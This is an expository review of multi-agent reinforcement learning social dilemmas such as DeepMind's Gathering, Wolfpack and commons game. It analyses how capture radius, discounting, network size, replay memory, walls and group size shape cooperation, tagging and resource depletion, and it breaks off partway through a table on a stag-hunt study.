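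A later experiment suggests that the problem is practical. In *A Sustainable Ecosystem through Emergent Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ritz, Ratke and colleagues trained predators to hunt fish-like prey that could reproduce. Predators inside a shared catch zone at a kill split a fixed reward equally, so with two predators a joint kill gave each of them half the reward of a lone kill. In Wolfpack's terms, the group bonus was 0.5. The share of kills with both predators in the zone still rose as the zone's radius increased. In one set of conditions, it went from 22 percent at a radius of 4 to 35 percent at 6 and 56 percent at 10.

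With three predators, the share of kills with all three in the zone rose from about 20 percent at the smallest radius to 56 percent at the largest, averaged over four predator speeds, but the number of kills per episode fell from about 9.0 to 7.5. This pattern fits a change in what counts as cooperation better than an improvement in group hunting, which would be expected to produce more kills. A wider zone may also have drawn in predators to collect a share without contributing to the hunt.

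Ritz and colleagues also changed the predators' speed without changing the zone. With a radius of 4 and ten prey at the start, slowing the predators from 0.05 to 0.03 (the prey could reach 0.08) raised the joint share from 22 to 96 percent. This is better evidence that the predators needed each other, but the joint share counts only successful hunts. Slow predators rarely succeed alone, so the share can rise without any improvement in teamwork. In one version with a risk of starvation, the slowest predators failed in 96 percent of episodes, mostly because they could hardly catch anything, yet practically all of their few kills were joint. Wolves per capture has the same weakness, so the number of kills should be reported with it.

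One way around both problems is to ask whether a group catches more than its members would by hunting independently. If a lone predator succeeds in 20 percent of episodes, two that ignore each other should succeed in about 36 percent, because both fail in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent. *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* (Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues, 2024) used a benchmark that assumes this independence. Its predators were independent learners using an extended deep Q-network. In one condition, every predator was rewarded when any of them caught the prey, as if the capture radius covered the whole map. In the other, only the predator that made the catch was rewarded, as if the radius were zero.

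When the predators were slower than the prey, pairs with shared rewards did much better than the benchmark, but pairs with individual rewards did not. Both predators mostly followed the prey when rewarded individually, whereas with shared rewards one chased while the other stayed elsewhere and blocked the prey's escape. Groups of three beat the benchmark with either kind of reward, and Tsutsui and colleagues suggest that predators could use the walls and each other's movements to trap the prey even without a shared reward.

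Wolves per capture can also miss a blocker, which can be essential to a kill while standing far from the prey. In Wolfpack with a small radius, the kill would count as a lone one. The blocker would also get no reward, so it would have little reason to learn the role.

A wolf inside the radius may also have contributed nothing. Zhao, Tang and colleagues tested this possibility in *Sharing is Not Needed* by dividing each kill's reward according to distance. A predator at distance d received a share proportional to (d + 1 − k)^(−s), where k is the smallest possible distance between two agents and s is a "selfish index". At s = 0, every predator received the same share wherever it was. At very high s, only the nearest predator received anything.

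Across the seven values they tested, groups killed more prey when more of the reward went to the nearest predator. When moving carried a penalty, predators that shared equally hardly moved. Wolfpack gives an extra reward for joint kills and has no stated penalty for moving, so this result does not contradict Leibo and colleagues' finding. But it shows that a wide radius can reward wolves for waiting while others hunt, and those wolves would count as cooperating under the wolves-per-capture measure.

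Free riding to save effort cannot fully explain why predators did poorly when they shared rewards. Zhao and colleagues took predators that had already learned to hunt well with individual rewards and trained them further with equal shares. Their performance fell even when movement carried no penalty. Tsutsui and colleagues found that sharing had the opposite effect in pairs, but the two studies used different learning methods and different rules for what counts as a kill, so it is hard to say why the results differ.

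### When the bonus is large but coordination is hard

If wolves share a kill unequally, the group bonus is an average, and some hunters may earn less than they would alone. *The effects of social rank and payoff structure* describes an experiment with evolving agents in which a successful lone hunt paid 5 points and a group hunt paid an average of either 6 or 10 points per hunter. In some versions, each hunter received 64 percent as much as the one ranked above it. For a pair averaging 6 points each, or 1.2 times the lone payoff, the higher-ranked hunter would then get about 7.3 and the lower-ranked one about 4.7, so only the higher-ranked hunter would gain from hunting together. With an average of 10 points, the lower-ranked hunter would get about 7.8, so both would gain.

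Even a large bonus may not lead agents to hunt together if they rarely discover how to coordinate. In *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, simulated robots that had already evolved to hunt hares could also hunt stags. A hare was worth 50. A stag was worth 50 to a robot hunting alone and 500 when robots hunted it together, so there was a tenfold bonus for cooperating and no risk of a smaller reward from going after a stag. Yet in 25 of 30 runs, the robots evolved to hunt alone, taking both kinds of prey. They switched completely to stags in only two runs.

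Agents are more likely to hunt in groups when they can't catch the prey alone. *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) gave predators explicit actions for joining and leaving a group, which makes membership easier to observe than in Wolfpack. The game also has a capture radius, but the reported experiments changed the supply of prey instead. The share of predators in groups fell almost to zero when rabbits were added, which a single predator can catch. It jumped soon after sheep were added, which only a group can catch.

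Wolfpack and Gathering differ mainly in how hard it is to coordinate. In Wolfpack, the defecting policy is easier to learn, because a lone wolf can chase the prey without watching its partner, while a cooperative wolf has to adjust to where its partner is. In Gathering, the defecting policy is harder to learn, because an attacker has to aim at a moving rival, while a peaceful agent can collect apples and mostly ignore the other player. Leibo and colleagues add that perfectly efficient apple collection would also need some coordination, so that two agents don't head for the same apple.

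Leibo and colleagues use this difference to explain why larger networks have opposite effects in the two games. A high rate of lone kills may mean that hunting alone earns more reward, or that the wolves never learned to hunt together. *Investigating Relational State Abstraction in Collaborative MARL* (2024) uses a different game, also called Wolfpack, that removes this ambiguity by requiring at least two predators next to the prey for a capture. A lone hunter earns nothing in that game, so predators that don't hunt together have failed to coordinate.

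In the original Wolfpack, the capture radius may affect how easily wolves learn to coordinate. Early in training, the wolves move mostly at random and can discover the bonus only when a partner happens to be near a kill. In the example with distances from 1 to 20, wolves would earn the bonus on 15 percent of early kills with a radius of 3 and on 50 percent with a radius of 10. A larger radius would give them many more chances to learn that a partner is valuable, but less reason to learn to bring that partner close.

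## Network size, patience and memory: changing the agent instead of the world

In their first two experiments, Leibo and colleagues changed the rules of Gathering and Wolfpack but kept the agents' design the same. In the third, they changed how much weight the agents gave to later rewards, how much past experience they kept for training, and how many hidden units their neural networks had.

The idea of changing the agent came from social psychology, which has linked people's cooperation to traits such as trust and concern for future consequences. The agents have no internal variable for trust, and Leibo and colleagues say their model addresses only the part of cooperation that arises from habit rather than conscious deliberation.

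For each change to the agent, the researchers plotted beam use against apple respawn time in Gathering, and the share of kills made by a lone wolf against the group bonus in Wolfpack.

| Change to the agent | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on later rewards | More beam use | More lone kills |
| Larger store of experience | Less beam use | Fewer lone kills |
| Larger network | More beam use | Fewer lone kills |

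Leibo and colleagues measured how each kind of agent behaved but did not compute an induced game for each, so the experiment does not show whether, for example, a larger network turns a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Patience and delayed rewards

Leibo and colleagues suggest that patient agents, those with a higher discount factor, attack more in Gathering because the benefit of tagging comes only later, when the attacker can collect apples without interference.

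In the toy model of Gathering, whether it is worth attacking a peaceful partner depends on the discount factor. With a supply of 1.5 apples per step, an agent that attacks loses 0.75 apples per step for the 5 steps it spends aiming, then gains an extra 0.25 per step for the 25 steps it has alone. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted loss is 3.7 apples and the discounted gain is 5.3, so attacking is worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is 3.1 and the gain is only 1.4. Attacking becomes worthwhile when the discount factor rises above about 0.965.

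At a supply of 2 apples per step, an agent gains nothing by removing a peaceful partner, so tagging isn't worthwhile however patient the agent is. This is why even the most patient agents did not learn to tag in the most plentiful settings.

They offer no explanation for the effect of patience in Wolfpack, and it is harder to explain. Suppose a wolf needs 10 steps to reach each new prey, and its partner would arrive 10 steps later. The wolf can kill at once for a reward of 1 and start the next hunt, or wait and receive the group bonus b. If it makes the same choice every time, waiting is better when

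b > 1 + 1/γ¹⁰,

where γ is the discount factor. The bonus has to exceed 3.9 if γ is 0.9 but only 2.1 if γ is 0.99. On this calculation, patient wolves should hunt together more, but the trained wolves did the opposite.

One possible reason is that the discount factor also affects how hard learning is. An agent with a factor of 0.9 mostly estimates rewards over the next 10 steps or so, while one with a factor of 0.99 estimates them over about 100. Many more chance events affect the longer total, so it is harder for a wolf to learn that waiting for its partner helped. If so, patient wolves might hunt alone because they failed to learn the better policy. Training them longer, or starting them from a policy that already hunts jointly, would test this.

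### A game in which patience removes the dilemma

*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2020) studies a different game, in which patience can remove the reasons to defect. The players share an environment that is either prosperous or degraded, and defection makes a collapse more likely. The game is simple enough that its payoffs can be calculated exactly, without training agents.

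In the lecture notes *Dynamic Interactions*, Barfuss works through a two-player version. In the prosperous state, each cooperator pays 5 into a common pot. The pot grows by 20 percent, and the two players split it equally. Two cooperators gain 1 each per year, and two defectors gain nothing. If only one player cooperates, the defector gains 3 and the cooperator loses 2. On their own, these payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma with greed and fear both equal to 2.

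Each year, the environment has a 2 percent chance of collapsing if both players defect, 1 percent if one does, and zero if neither does. After a collapse, both players receive a bad payoff, m, every year until the environment recovers, and the chance of recovery is 1 in 10,000 per year. Players cannot retaliate or make agreements, because their choices depend only on the current state.

The long-term payoffs for always cooperating or always defecting in the prosperous state form a two-by-two table, like the tables for Gathering and Wolfpack. With m = −5, Barfuss's formulas give the following values, scaled so that a steady payoff of 1 per year has a value of 1.

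| Discount factor | R | P | S | T | Greed | Fear | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 1.00 | −1.27 | −2.43 | 1.85 | 0.85 | 1.16 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.98 | 1.00 | −2.52 | −3.00 | 0.32 | −0.68 | 0.48 | Stag Hunt |
| 0.998 | 1.00 | −4.53 | −4.48 | −3.62 | −4.62 | −0.05 | No dilemma |

Greed disappears at a discount factor of about 0.97, because a possible collapse then outweighs the immediate gain from exploiting a cooperator. Fear disappears only at about 0.995. A player whose partner always defects can halve the yearly risk of collapse by cooperating but cannot remove it, so cooperating is worthwhile only if the player is very patient.

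The severity of the collapse also matters. If m is −1, greed disappears at about 0.99, but fear remains however patient the players are. If m is −50, greed disappears at 0.74 and fear at 0.76. Barfuss's thesis, *Learning dynamics and decision paradigms in social-ecological dilemmas*, likewise finds that cooperation can remain stable among quite short-sighted agents, but only if they expect a collapse to do great damage. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020) reports that with more players, the collapse has to be more severe to make them cooperate.

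### Why patience can work in opposite directions

A patient agent gives more weight to later outcomes. In Gathering, an attacker gives up some apples now and has the map to itself later. The attack does no lasting damage to the apple supply, so a patient agent has no shared future loss to weigh against its private gain. In the model of Barfuss and colleagues, by contrast, a defector gains immediately but causes a later loss for everyone.

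*Social Dilemmas, Time Preferences and Technology Adoption in a Commons Problem* (Joosten, 2011) makes a similar point about fishing. One technology lets the fish recover fully, while another gives a high catch now and lower catches later. The same lake and technologies can produce different social dilemmas, depending on how the people fishing discount the future.

Patience can also support cooperation through reputation. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), Q-learning agents with reputations cooperated much more at higher discount factors, because a good reputation brings rewards later. Cooperation emerged only when agents were both patient and slow to adjust their value estimates. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) found that patience had a similar effect on most of the language models it tested, in a game where agents gossip about each other's donations.

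The agents in Gathering have no such reputations. Their policies depend only on what they currently see, so an agent's decision to fire its beam cannot depend on whether its partner was peaceful 50 steps ago. This removes one of the main ways patience could lead to cooperation.

The two studies also calculated payoffs differently. Barfuss and colleagues included the discount factor directly in the payoffs, so changing it changes the table even if the strategies stay the same. Leibo and colleagues define payoffs with discounting in their theory, but they describe filling their tables with the rewards from whole episodes. If those rewards were undiscounted, the discount factor could change a table only by changing the policies agents learned.

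### A larger store of experience

An agent uses its store of experience only to train its network, not to choose actions. At 1,000 steps per episode, the default store of 100,000 transitions covers about the last 100 episodes. Leibo and colleagues compared this default with a store of 1 million, which covers about the last 1,000.

*The Memory Curse* (2026) studied a different kind of memory, a record of earlier play that language models saw when they made each choice. In one of its dilemmas, the model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time with a history length of 1, but 25 percent with a history length of 80. That result does not conflict with the finding that a larger store reduced defection in both DeepMind games, because the size of the store affects what an agent learns from rather than what it knows when it acts.

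Leibo and colleagues argue that a larger store gives an agent more experience of its partner's behaviour. They say this helps the wolves in Wolfpack learn to coordinate, while in Gathering it helps agents more with learning to dodge than with learning to aim.

The explanation for Gathering needs another step, because beam use counts misses as well as hits. If targets dodge better, attackers might fire more often to get the same number of tags. For beam use to fall, the agents must also learn that firing has become less worthwhile. Recording shots per tag would show whether this happened.

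A larger store also contains older experience, which may describe a partner whose behaviour has since changed. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) identifies this as a serious problem for independent learners. In a different kind of multi-agent system, *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that learning was more stable with a store of 5,000 episodes than one of 20,000.

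The explanation based on extra experience fits the two games better than the one based on outdated experience. Outdated experience could explain the result in Gathering without any improvement in dodging. Where beam use changed during training, it almost always rose, so agents that adapt more slowly could be at an earlier and more peaceful stage. But slower learning should also delay coordination in Wolfpack, where the larger store made joint hunting more common.

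### Larger networks and the harder policy

Leibo and colleagues suggest that the number of hidden units could be seen as an agent's cognitive capacity. Larger networks had opposite effects in the two games, so the results do not support a general claim that smarter AI is more aggressive. In Gathering, they say in their blog post, agents with larger networks tagged more at every level of apple scarcity they tried.

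They think this is because extra capacity helps most with whichever policy is harder to learn, which is attacking in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack.

The networks in these experiments were tiny by current standards. An agent's view is 16 by 21 squares with three colour values each, or 1,008 numbers. If every number feeds into all 32 units of the first layer, the default network has about 33,600 adjustable values. The network has to use these values both to recognise apples, walls and the other player and to estimate how much each of the eight actions is worth in each situation.

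A small network might fail to attack because it cannot represent a good attacking policy, or because it can represent one but does not find it through trial and error. Researchers could tell which by training a small network to copy the actions of a large, aggressive one. If the copy attacks well, the small network has enough capacity, and the difficulty is in finding the policy through trial and error.

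Evidence from another hunting game suggests that agents can cooperate without a complicated policy. Tsutsui and colleagues analysed their trained networks and used the results to write a short set of rules for their predators. Predators following these rules behaved broadly like those controlled by the networks. A policy that is simple to write down can still be hard to discover, particularly if two agents have to learn their parts at the same time.

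The learning-difficulty explanation fits the results in both games, but Leibo and colleagues do not measure difficulty separately. A stronger test would change the difficulty within one game. In Gathering, a wider beam would make aiming easier, so the difference between small and large networks should shrink. In Wolfpack, showing each wolf where its partner is should have a similar effect.

### Could network size change the payoff table?

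Larger networks could change the type of game even if the rules stay the same. Suppose that in the toy model of Gathering, 1.5 apples appear per step and a tagged player is gone for 25 steps. If agents with small networks need 10 steps to tag a rival, greed is −0.04 and fear is 0.07, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. If agents with large networks need only 5 steps, greed is 0.08 and fear is 0.25, which makes it a Prisoner's Dilemma. But if larger networks also make agents better at dodging, tagging might still take 10 steps, and the game would remain a Stag Hunt.

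To test whether network size changes the sign of greed or fear, researchers would need to train many agents of each size in the same environments and sort them into cooperators and defectors with the same behavioural cut-offs. They would then play cooperators and defectors of each size against each other and check whether chance variation could explain any change in sign. Agents should face partners of the same size, because otherwise a large defector might beat a small cooperator by being better at the game.

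Matching the agents' network sizes would not remove every effect of skill. Suppose small-network and large-network agents aim equally well, taking 5 steps to tag a rival, but small-network agents can collect at most 0.75 apples per step and large-network agents can collect 1. If 1.5 apples appear per step, two peaceful agents of either size collect 0.75 each. Small-network agents are already collecting as fast as they can, so they gain nothing by removing a partner, while large-network agents could collect more alone. Greed is −0.13 for the small networks and 0.08 for the large ones.

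Agents that are better at collecting apples could become more aggressive even if aiming were no harder to learn than gathering, because they would leave fewer apples on the map and have more idle moments when they lose no apples by firing. In Wolfpack, two wolves that are better at chasing may reach the prey at about the same time, so more kills would count as joint even if the wolves coordinated no better. Measuring how fast each agent collects apples or catches prey when alone would show how large these differences in skill are.

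Another possible explanation is that larger networks learn faster, so they may be ahead at the end of a fixed training period even if smaller ones would eventually catch up. This is compatible with the learning-difficulty explanation, but network size would then affect how soon agents learn the harder policy, not whether they can learn it. Comparing learning curves for each size, with training continued until behaviour stops changing, would show whether smaller networks catch up.

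Random exploration can also affect cooperation. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) found that agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma were more likely to learn to cooperate when they explored less and made smaller updates. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also links exploration to a breakdown of cooperation among agents that play with their neighbours on a grid.

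Leibo and colleagues describe a single exploration schedule, so larger networks probably did not take fewer random actions. But the same randomness could harm agents with small networks more. Late in training, one action in ten is random. If a wolf waits next to its prey for 10 steps, and one of its eight actions would make it touch the prey, it has a 12 percent chance of accidentally making the kill too early. A larger network might learn to wait a square further away. Repeating the comparison with less exploration would show how much of the difference between network sizes depends on such accidents.

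## The commons game: scarcity that the agents cause themselves

Each apple in Gathering returns on a fixed timer, so the researchers decide how scarce apples are. Julien Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the commons game in 2017, in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Scarcity in this game depends on how the players harvest, because apples regrow faster when more remain nearby, and a patch that the players strip bare stays bare until the next episode.

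### How harvesting changes the supply

Twelve agents share the map. At each step, the probability that a new apple appears in an empty spot depends on how many apples lie within 2 squares of it. If there are none, no apple can appear. The probability is 0.01 with one or two apples nearby (an average wait of 100 steps), 0.05 with three or four (20 steps), and 0.1 with more (10 steps). By picking apples, the agents can therefore lengthen the equivalent of Gathering's apple respawn time.

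An invented patch with ten spots shows how much this matters. For simplicity, suppose that every spot counts as near every other.

| Apples left in the patch | Chance per empty spot | New apples per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

An agent that strips this patch gets ten apples and then nothing. If it takes five and then picks only what regrows, it gets about 500 apples over a 1,000-step episode.

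Agents can learn to harvest like this when they are alone. Perolat and colleagues trained a single agent on a small map, and it came close to the best possible harvesting route. Restraint is harder when agents share the apples. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which describes a later version of the game, explains that a lone agent has no reason to take the last apple in a patch except near the end of an episode, but an agent in a group may take it because another agent otherwise might.

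In the invented patch, one remaining apple takes about 30 undisturbed steps to grow back to five. If twelve agents then shared the regrowth equally, each would get about 0.04 apples per step, and the agent that had left the last apple would need another 24 steps to make up for it. If a rival takes that apple before the patch regrows, the agent gets nothing for leaving it.

The players also have a beam. One hit removes a player for 25 steps, whereas Gathering requires two hits. As in Gathering, a hit does not directly change either player's points, and the agents were independent learners with small deep Q-networks.

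### Plenty, depletion and recovery

Perolat and colleagues tracked the whole group through training with three measures: the total harvest, peace (the average number of players in the game) and sustainability (the average time step at which agents collect their apples). If agents harvest evenly through a 1,000-step episode, sustainability is about 500. If they finish every apple by the halfway point, sustainability cannot exceed 500 and will usually be far lower.

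Training went through three phases, which the researchers call naivety, tragedy and maturity.

Apples stayed plentiful for about the first 900 episodes. The agents began by wandering at random and picking the apples they came across, which happened to leave the patches healthy, and the total harvest was close to its peak. Tagging declined, and Perolat and colleagues say this was because the agents learned that it brought them no benefit. Part of the decline would have happened anyway, because an agent acting at random fires on one step in eight, and the share of random actions was falling.

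Then each agent became so good at finding apples that all of them ended up worse off. From about episode 900, they depleted the patches so fast that at the height of this phase nothing was left to regrow by about step 500. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when moving at random.

Recovery began at about episode 1,500. With few apples left, agents learned that removing a rival by tagging it let them take apples that the rival would have taken. As training continued, they also tagged each other when apples were less scarce, and eventually when apples were plentiful. Peace fell steadily while the total harvest and sustainability rose, ending slightly above their original levels.

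In Gathering, the agents in scarce and plentiful conditions were different agents that had trained separately. Here the same twelve learners went from plenty to scarcity and most of the way back. They rarely tagged in the first period of plenty but tagged often in the second. How much a group fights therefore depends on what the agents have already learned as well as on the current supply of apples.

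Tagging helped the group because a tagged agent cannot harvest. Suppose each agent tags another once every 100 steps of play. Each is then also tagged about once per 100 steps of play and spends 25 of every 125 steps out of the game, so an average of 9.6 of the twelve are harvesting. With a removal time of 50 steps, as in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), the average would be 8. That paper likewise says that tagging can reduce the effective size of the group and make the dilemma less severe. A longer removal time gives an agent more reason to attack in both games, but in the commons game it also gives the apples more time to grow back.

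To check that tagging was responsible, Perolat and colleagues repeated the training without the beam. The agents then often ran out of apples before the end of the episode, and sustainability ended considerably lower. This is good evidence that the recovery did not come from agents learning to leave apples alone. Although tagging prevented a collapse, the recovered harvest was still only slightly better than that of agents moving at random.

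*Stochastic ultimatum game* (2026) describes a related mechanism in an evolutionary model where the owner of a resource and a partner must agree on how to split it before they can exploit it. When the resource grows slowly, spiteful behaviour dominates while the resource is depleted. Spite prevents agreements, which gives the resource time to recover. When the resource grows quickly, spite stays rare.

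However, giving agents a beam does not guarantee a recovery. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trained ten independent learners in a recreated version of the game. Without any extra mechanism, the average harvest peaked at about 67 apples per agent early in training and then declined to about 50, while sustainability fell from about 480 to 260. Training continued for more than 5,000 episodes, whereas the original group began to recover after 1,500. The new agents may not have recovered because they could see only 5 squares in each direction, compared with 20 squares ahead in the original, which may have made rivals harder to find and hit. The two studies also used different maps and group sizes.

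Wu and Silva raised the average harvest substantially, to more than 110 apples, by rewarding agents for a good reputation. An agent's reputation suffered if others saw it eat one of the last two apples in view or fire at an agent in good standing, and improved if it left such an apple alone. Agents with reputations also spent less time tagged out than agents without them. Conflict can keep apples growing too, but restraint worked better in this version of the game.

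### The same rules, a different game

Perolat and colleagues also examined the agents' incentives at two points in training. They used a Schelling diagram, the payoff plot for larger groups introduced earlier, to compare policies that used the beam with those that did not.

After 500 episodes, replacing a tagger with a non-tagger lowered everyone else's payoff, whether or not they tagged. Tagging helped the group by taking harvesters out of play.

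After 3,000 episodes, a tagger earned more than a non-tagger however many of the others tagged. Tagging was therefore the dominant choice, and the only equilibrium was for all twelve agents to tag. Yet the group collected the most with seven non-taggers and five taggers. Once more than five agents were non-taggers, replacing another tagger with a non-tagger helped the remaining taggers and hurt the non-taggers. Both had one fewer agent tagging them, but the non-taggers also faced more competition for apples and could not remove anyone themselves.

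The regrowth probabilities and the beam were the same at both points. Only the policies had changed, from clumsy harvesting to fast harvesting. The induced game therefore did change with the trained policies here, which was only a possibility for Gathering.

The group's total is highest with seven non-taggers, which also makes it hard to say which behaviour is cooperative. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis and colleagues require that the group always earns more when one more player cooperates. Not tagging fails this requirement here, because the total falls when an eighth agent stops tagging. Leaving some apples to regrow may well meet it. Counting tags and counting surviving apples could therefore give different answers about whether the same group became more cooperative during training, even if both counts are accurate.

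### Territories, walls and inequality

Tagging can also keep others away from a patch. In one experiment, Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve agents use the beam. This agent learned to stay in a small part of the map, drive others out and harvest sustainably there. The other eleven depleted most of the remaining map, and the tagger collected more apples than they did.

Like a lone agent, an agent with its own territory gets the full benefit of every apple it leaves to grow. But only one agent in this experiment had a weapon, the beam. To see whether equally armed agents would also end up with territories, the researchers gave the beam to all twelve and changed the walls.

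The experiment compared three maps with the same apples in the same places. On the first, walls enclosed each region except for a single entrance. The second had two more entrances to each region, and the third had no interior walls. A fourth map had single entrances like the first, but apples in one corner grew closer together and so came back faster.

The researchers measured equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. With twelve agents, equality is 1 if all earn the same and about 0.08 if one agent collects everything. Equality was lower where a single entrance made a region easy to defend, because the first agent to learn how to keep others out could take most of the rewards for a long time. The others eventually caught up on the map with equal regions but never did on the map with one rich corner. Learning first brought no such advantage on maps with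 extra entrances or no walls.

The first three maps had identical apples, so the amount of food cannot explain why equality differed between them, but the walls changed who could reach the apples.

Agents could in principle share a defended region by taking turns, which would produce as many apples with less inequality. *Melting Pot 2.0* reports that its researchers have never seen agents learn to do this on their own. It also notes that taking turns would not raise its usual score, the average reward per player, because that score ignores how the apples are distributed.

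*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether walls also make it easier to avoid depletion. Agents that received part of each other's rewards were trained on three maps: an open one, one with rooms that a single player can defend, and one whose rooms have two entrances and need two defenders. The first column below shows how much an agent values an apple that another agent collects, relative to one it collects itself. The other columns show the average returns.

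| Value of another's apple | Open map | One entrance | Two entrances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 71 | 69 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 191 | 136 |
| 0.5 | 283 | 311 | 292 |
| 0.75 | 393 | 323 | 328 |
| 1 | 420 | 338 | 342 |

When agents valued only their own apples, walls made almost no difference. When they valued another agent's apple at a quarter of their own, returns more than doubled on the map with one entrance but hardly changed on the open map. Walls therefore seem to reduce how much agents need to value each other's apples, without removing the need. Defensible rooms were not enough to make purely selfish agents harvest sustainably, which is less encouraging than the lone tagger's success.

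The walls also limited the damage from a single defector. On the open map, one defector could severely reduce everyone's returns by taking the last apples in patch after patch. On the map with single-entrance rooms, that much damage required more than one defector. A defector that had emptied one room still had to find the entrance to the other.

### More players, same apples

Researchers can also make apples scarcer by adding players. Willis and colleagues used a version of the game with four large and two small patches of apples. They started with one agent and added others one at a time, up to seven, training for 9,000 episodes at each group size.

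An agent playing alone collected the most apples. All five training runs still had good outcomes with two to four players, but the harvest collapsed with five to seven. In the worst outcomes, the whole group collected only about 100 apples because it quickly ate everything and left nothing to regrow.

Agents in the larger groups had also trained for longer, which could partly explain the collapse. A further experiment makes this less likely, because seven agents that had each learned to harvest alone also did not reach a cooperative outcome when the researchers put them directly into a shared game without shared rewards.

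With more players, there are fewer apples per player, and each player bears a smaller share of the damage it causes. Making the map larger in proportion to the group would keep the number of apples per player constant and show how much the smaller share of damage matters.

Willis and colleagues' measure of conflicting incentives, mentioned earlier, is called the self-interest level. Suppose each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. An agent's new reward is then

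s × own reward + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × the sum of the others' rewards.

At s = 1, agents are purely selfish. At s = 1/n, an apple is worth the same to an agent no matter who collects it. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share agents can keep while all still prefer to cooperate. The lower s* is, the stronger the selfish incentives are and the more agents must share to resolve the conflict.

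To estimate it, the researchers trained seven agents until they settled into selfish behaviour, then lowered s in stages and continued training. They looked for the largest s at which the group did about as well as it did at the best value they tested. This is a demanding test because the agents start from a bad outcome and have to abandon habits that already work for them individually.

For this game, the estimate was at least 0.29 and below 0.33, so each agent had to give away roughly 70 percent of its reward before the group reliably recovered. At s = 0.29, another agent's apple is worth about 40 percent of one's own. Figures from *SocialJax* point to a similar range, since returns on its open map jumped when the value of another agent's apple rose from 25 to 50 percent of one's own, although they kept improving after that.

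A simple model connects the self-interest level to the number of players. Suppose that taking one extra apple now costs the group C apples later, and that the loss falls equally on all n players. A selfish agent gains 1 and loses C/n, so it takes the apple if n is larger than C. With sharing, it keeps only s of the apple. Its loss is still C/n, because it now bears less of its own loss but a part of everybody else's. It therefore leaves the apple alone if s is less than C/n, and the self-interest level is

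s* = C/n,

or 1 if C is larger than n.

If C were 4.5, a group of four selfish players would leave the apple and a group of five would take it, which matches where the groups collapsed. But with seven players, s* would be 0.64, about twice the measured value. The measured value implies a C of only 2.1 to 2.3.

The two experiments probably differ because their agents started with different policies. When the groups of two to four began learning together, they already harvested sustainably, so taking an extra apple from a healthy patch did real damage. The test of the self-interest level began with agents that stripped every patch. If the others are about to take the remaining apples anyway, one agent's restraint saves very little, and C is small. If this is right, a group needs much more sharing to recover from depletion than to avoid it. Consistent with this explanation, the group whose agents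 came directly from harvesting alone did reach a cooperative outcome with s slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly.

Willis and colleagues found that a defector earned more than a cooperator however many of the others cooperated, so the game had both greed and fear. In all three *SocialJax* versions, by contrast, an agent did better by cooperating if everyone else did, which leaves fear without greed, the pattern of a Stag Hunt. The two studies used different maps, different learning methods and different policies to represent cooperation. Guo and colleagues took their cooperative policies from agents that shared all rewards, while Willis and colleagues took theirs from agents trained at the self-interest level. It would therefore be risky to classify the commons game as a single type of dilemma.

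Even with full sharing, the seven agents in Willis and colleagues' experiment collected less than one agent could alone. The researchers point out that all seven would have been better off if one had harvested while the other six stood idle in an empty corner. Tagging also reduces the number of agents harvesting, but it does so by force, and selfish agents keep what they collect instead of sharing it.

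Willis and colleagues left the effects of scarcity, and of letting agents sanction each other, for future work. In the simple model, scarcity could raise or lower the level. If apples regrow more slowly, taking one from a healthy patch prevents fewer apples from growing before the episode ends, which lowers C. But a patch is also more likely to run out completely, which raises C. *Melting Pot 2.0* uses slower regrowth, with probabilities of 0.025 for three or more nearby apples, 0.005 for two and 0.001 for one. A natural first test would be to repeat the measurement on the same map with these values and the original ones.

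Two other studies changed the supply and the number of agents together. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) varied the abundance of a shared resource and used groups of 8 to 64 learning agents. Agents given a common signal avoided depletion in a wider range of environments, so how abundant the resource must be for a group also depends on how well its members can coordinate.

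In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026), agents could forage for a wild plant or water a domesticated one. Farming emerged only when the wild plant grew slowly and the population was small. Slow growth gave the agents a reason to tend a crop, so scarcity encouraged farming instead of conflict. In larger groups, however, cheaters could live off the work of others.

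## A stag hunt with random movement: a known matrix does not settle what agents learn

In the commons game, training changed the payoff table while the rules stayed the same. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Mustafa Yasir and colleagues kept the rewards of a small hunting game fixed and changed only how much of the game was random.

Two agents move on a 5 by 5 grid with a stag and some plants. If they reach the stag together, each gets 25 points. An agent that reaches it alone loses 1 point, and an agent that forages gets 2, whatever its partner does. Nesterov-Rappoport (2022) built an earlier version in *The Evolution of Trust* to study how the riskiness of hunting affects learning. Yasir and colleagues adapted it so that an episode is closer to a single choice. Two agents that always hunt together earn a combined 50 points per episode, and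 two that always forage earn 4.

The researchers either fixed or randomised where the agents started, where the stag started and how the stag moved, which gave eight variants. They trained agents five times in each variant. The agents learned independently, like those in Gathering and Wolfpack, but used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly.

| Starting positions | Stag moves predictably | Stag moves at random |
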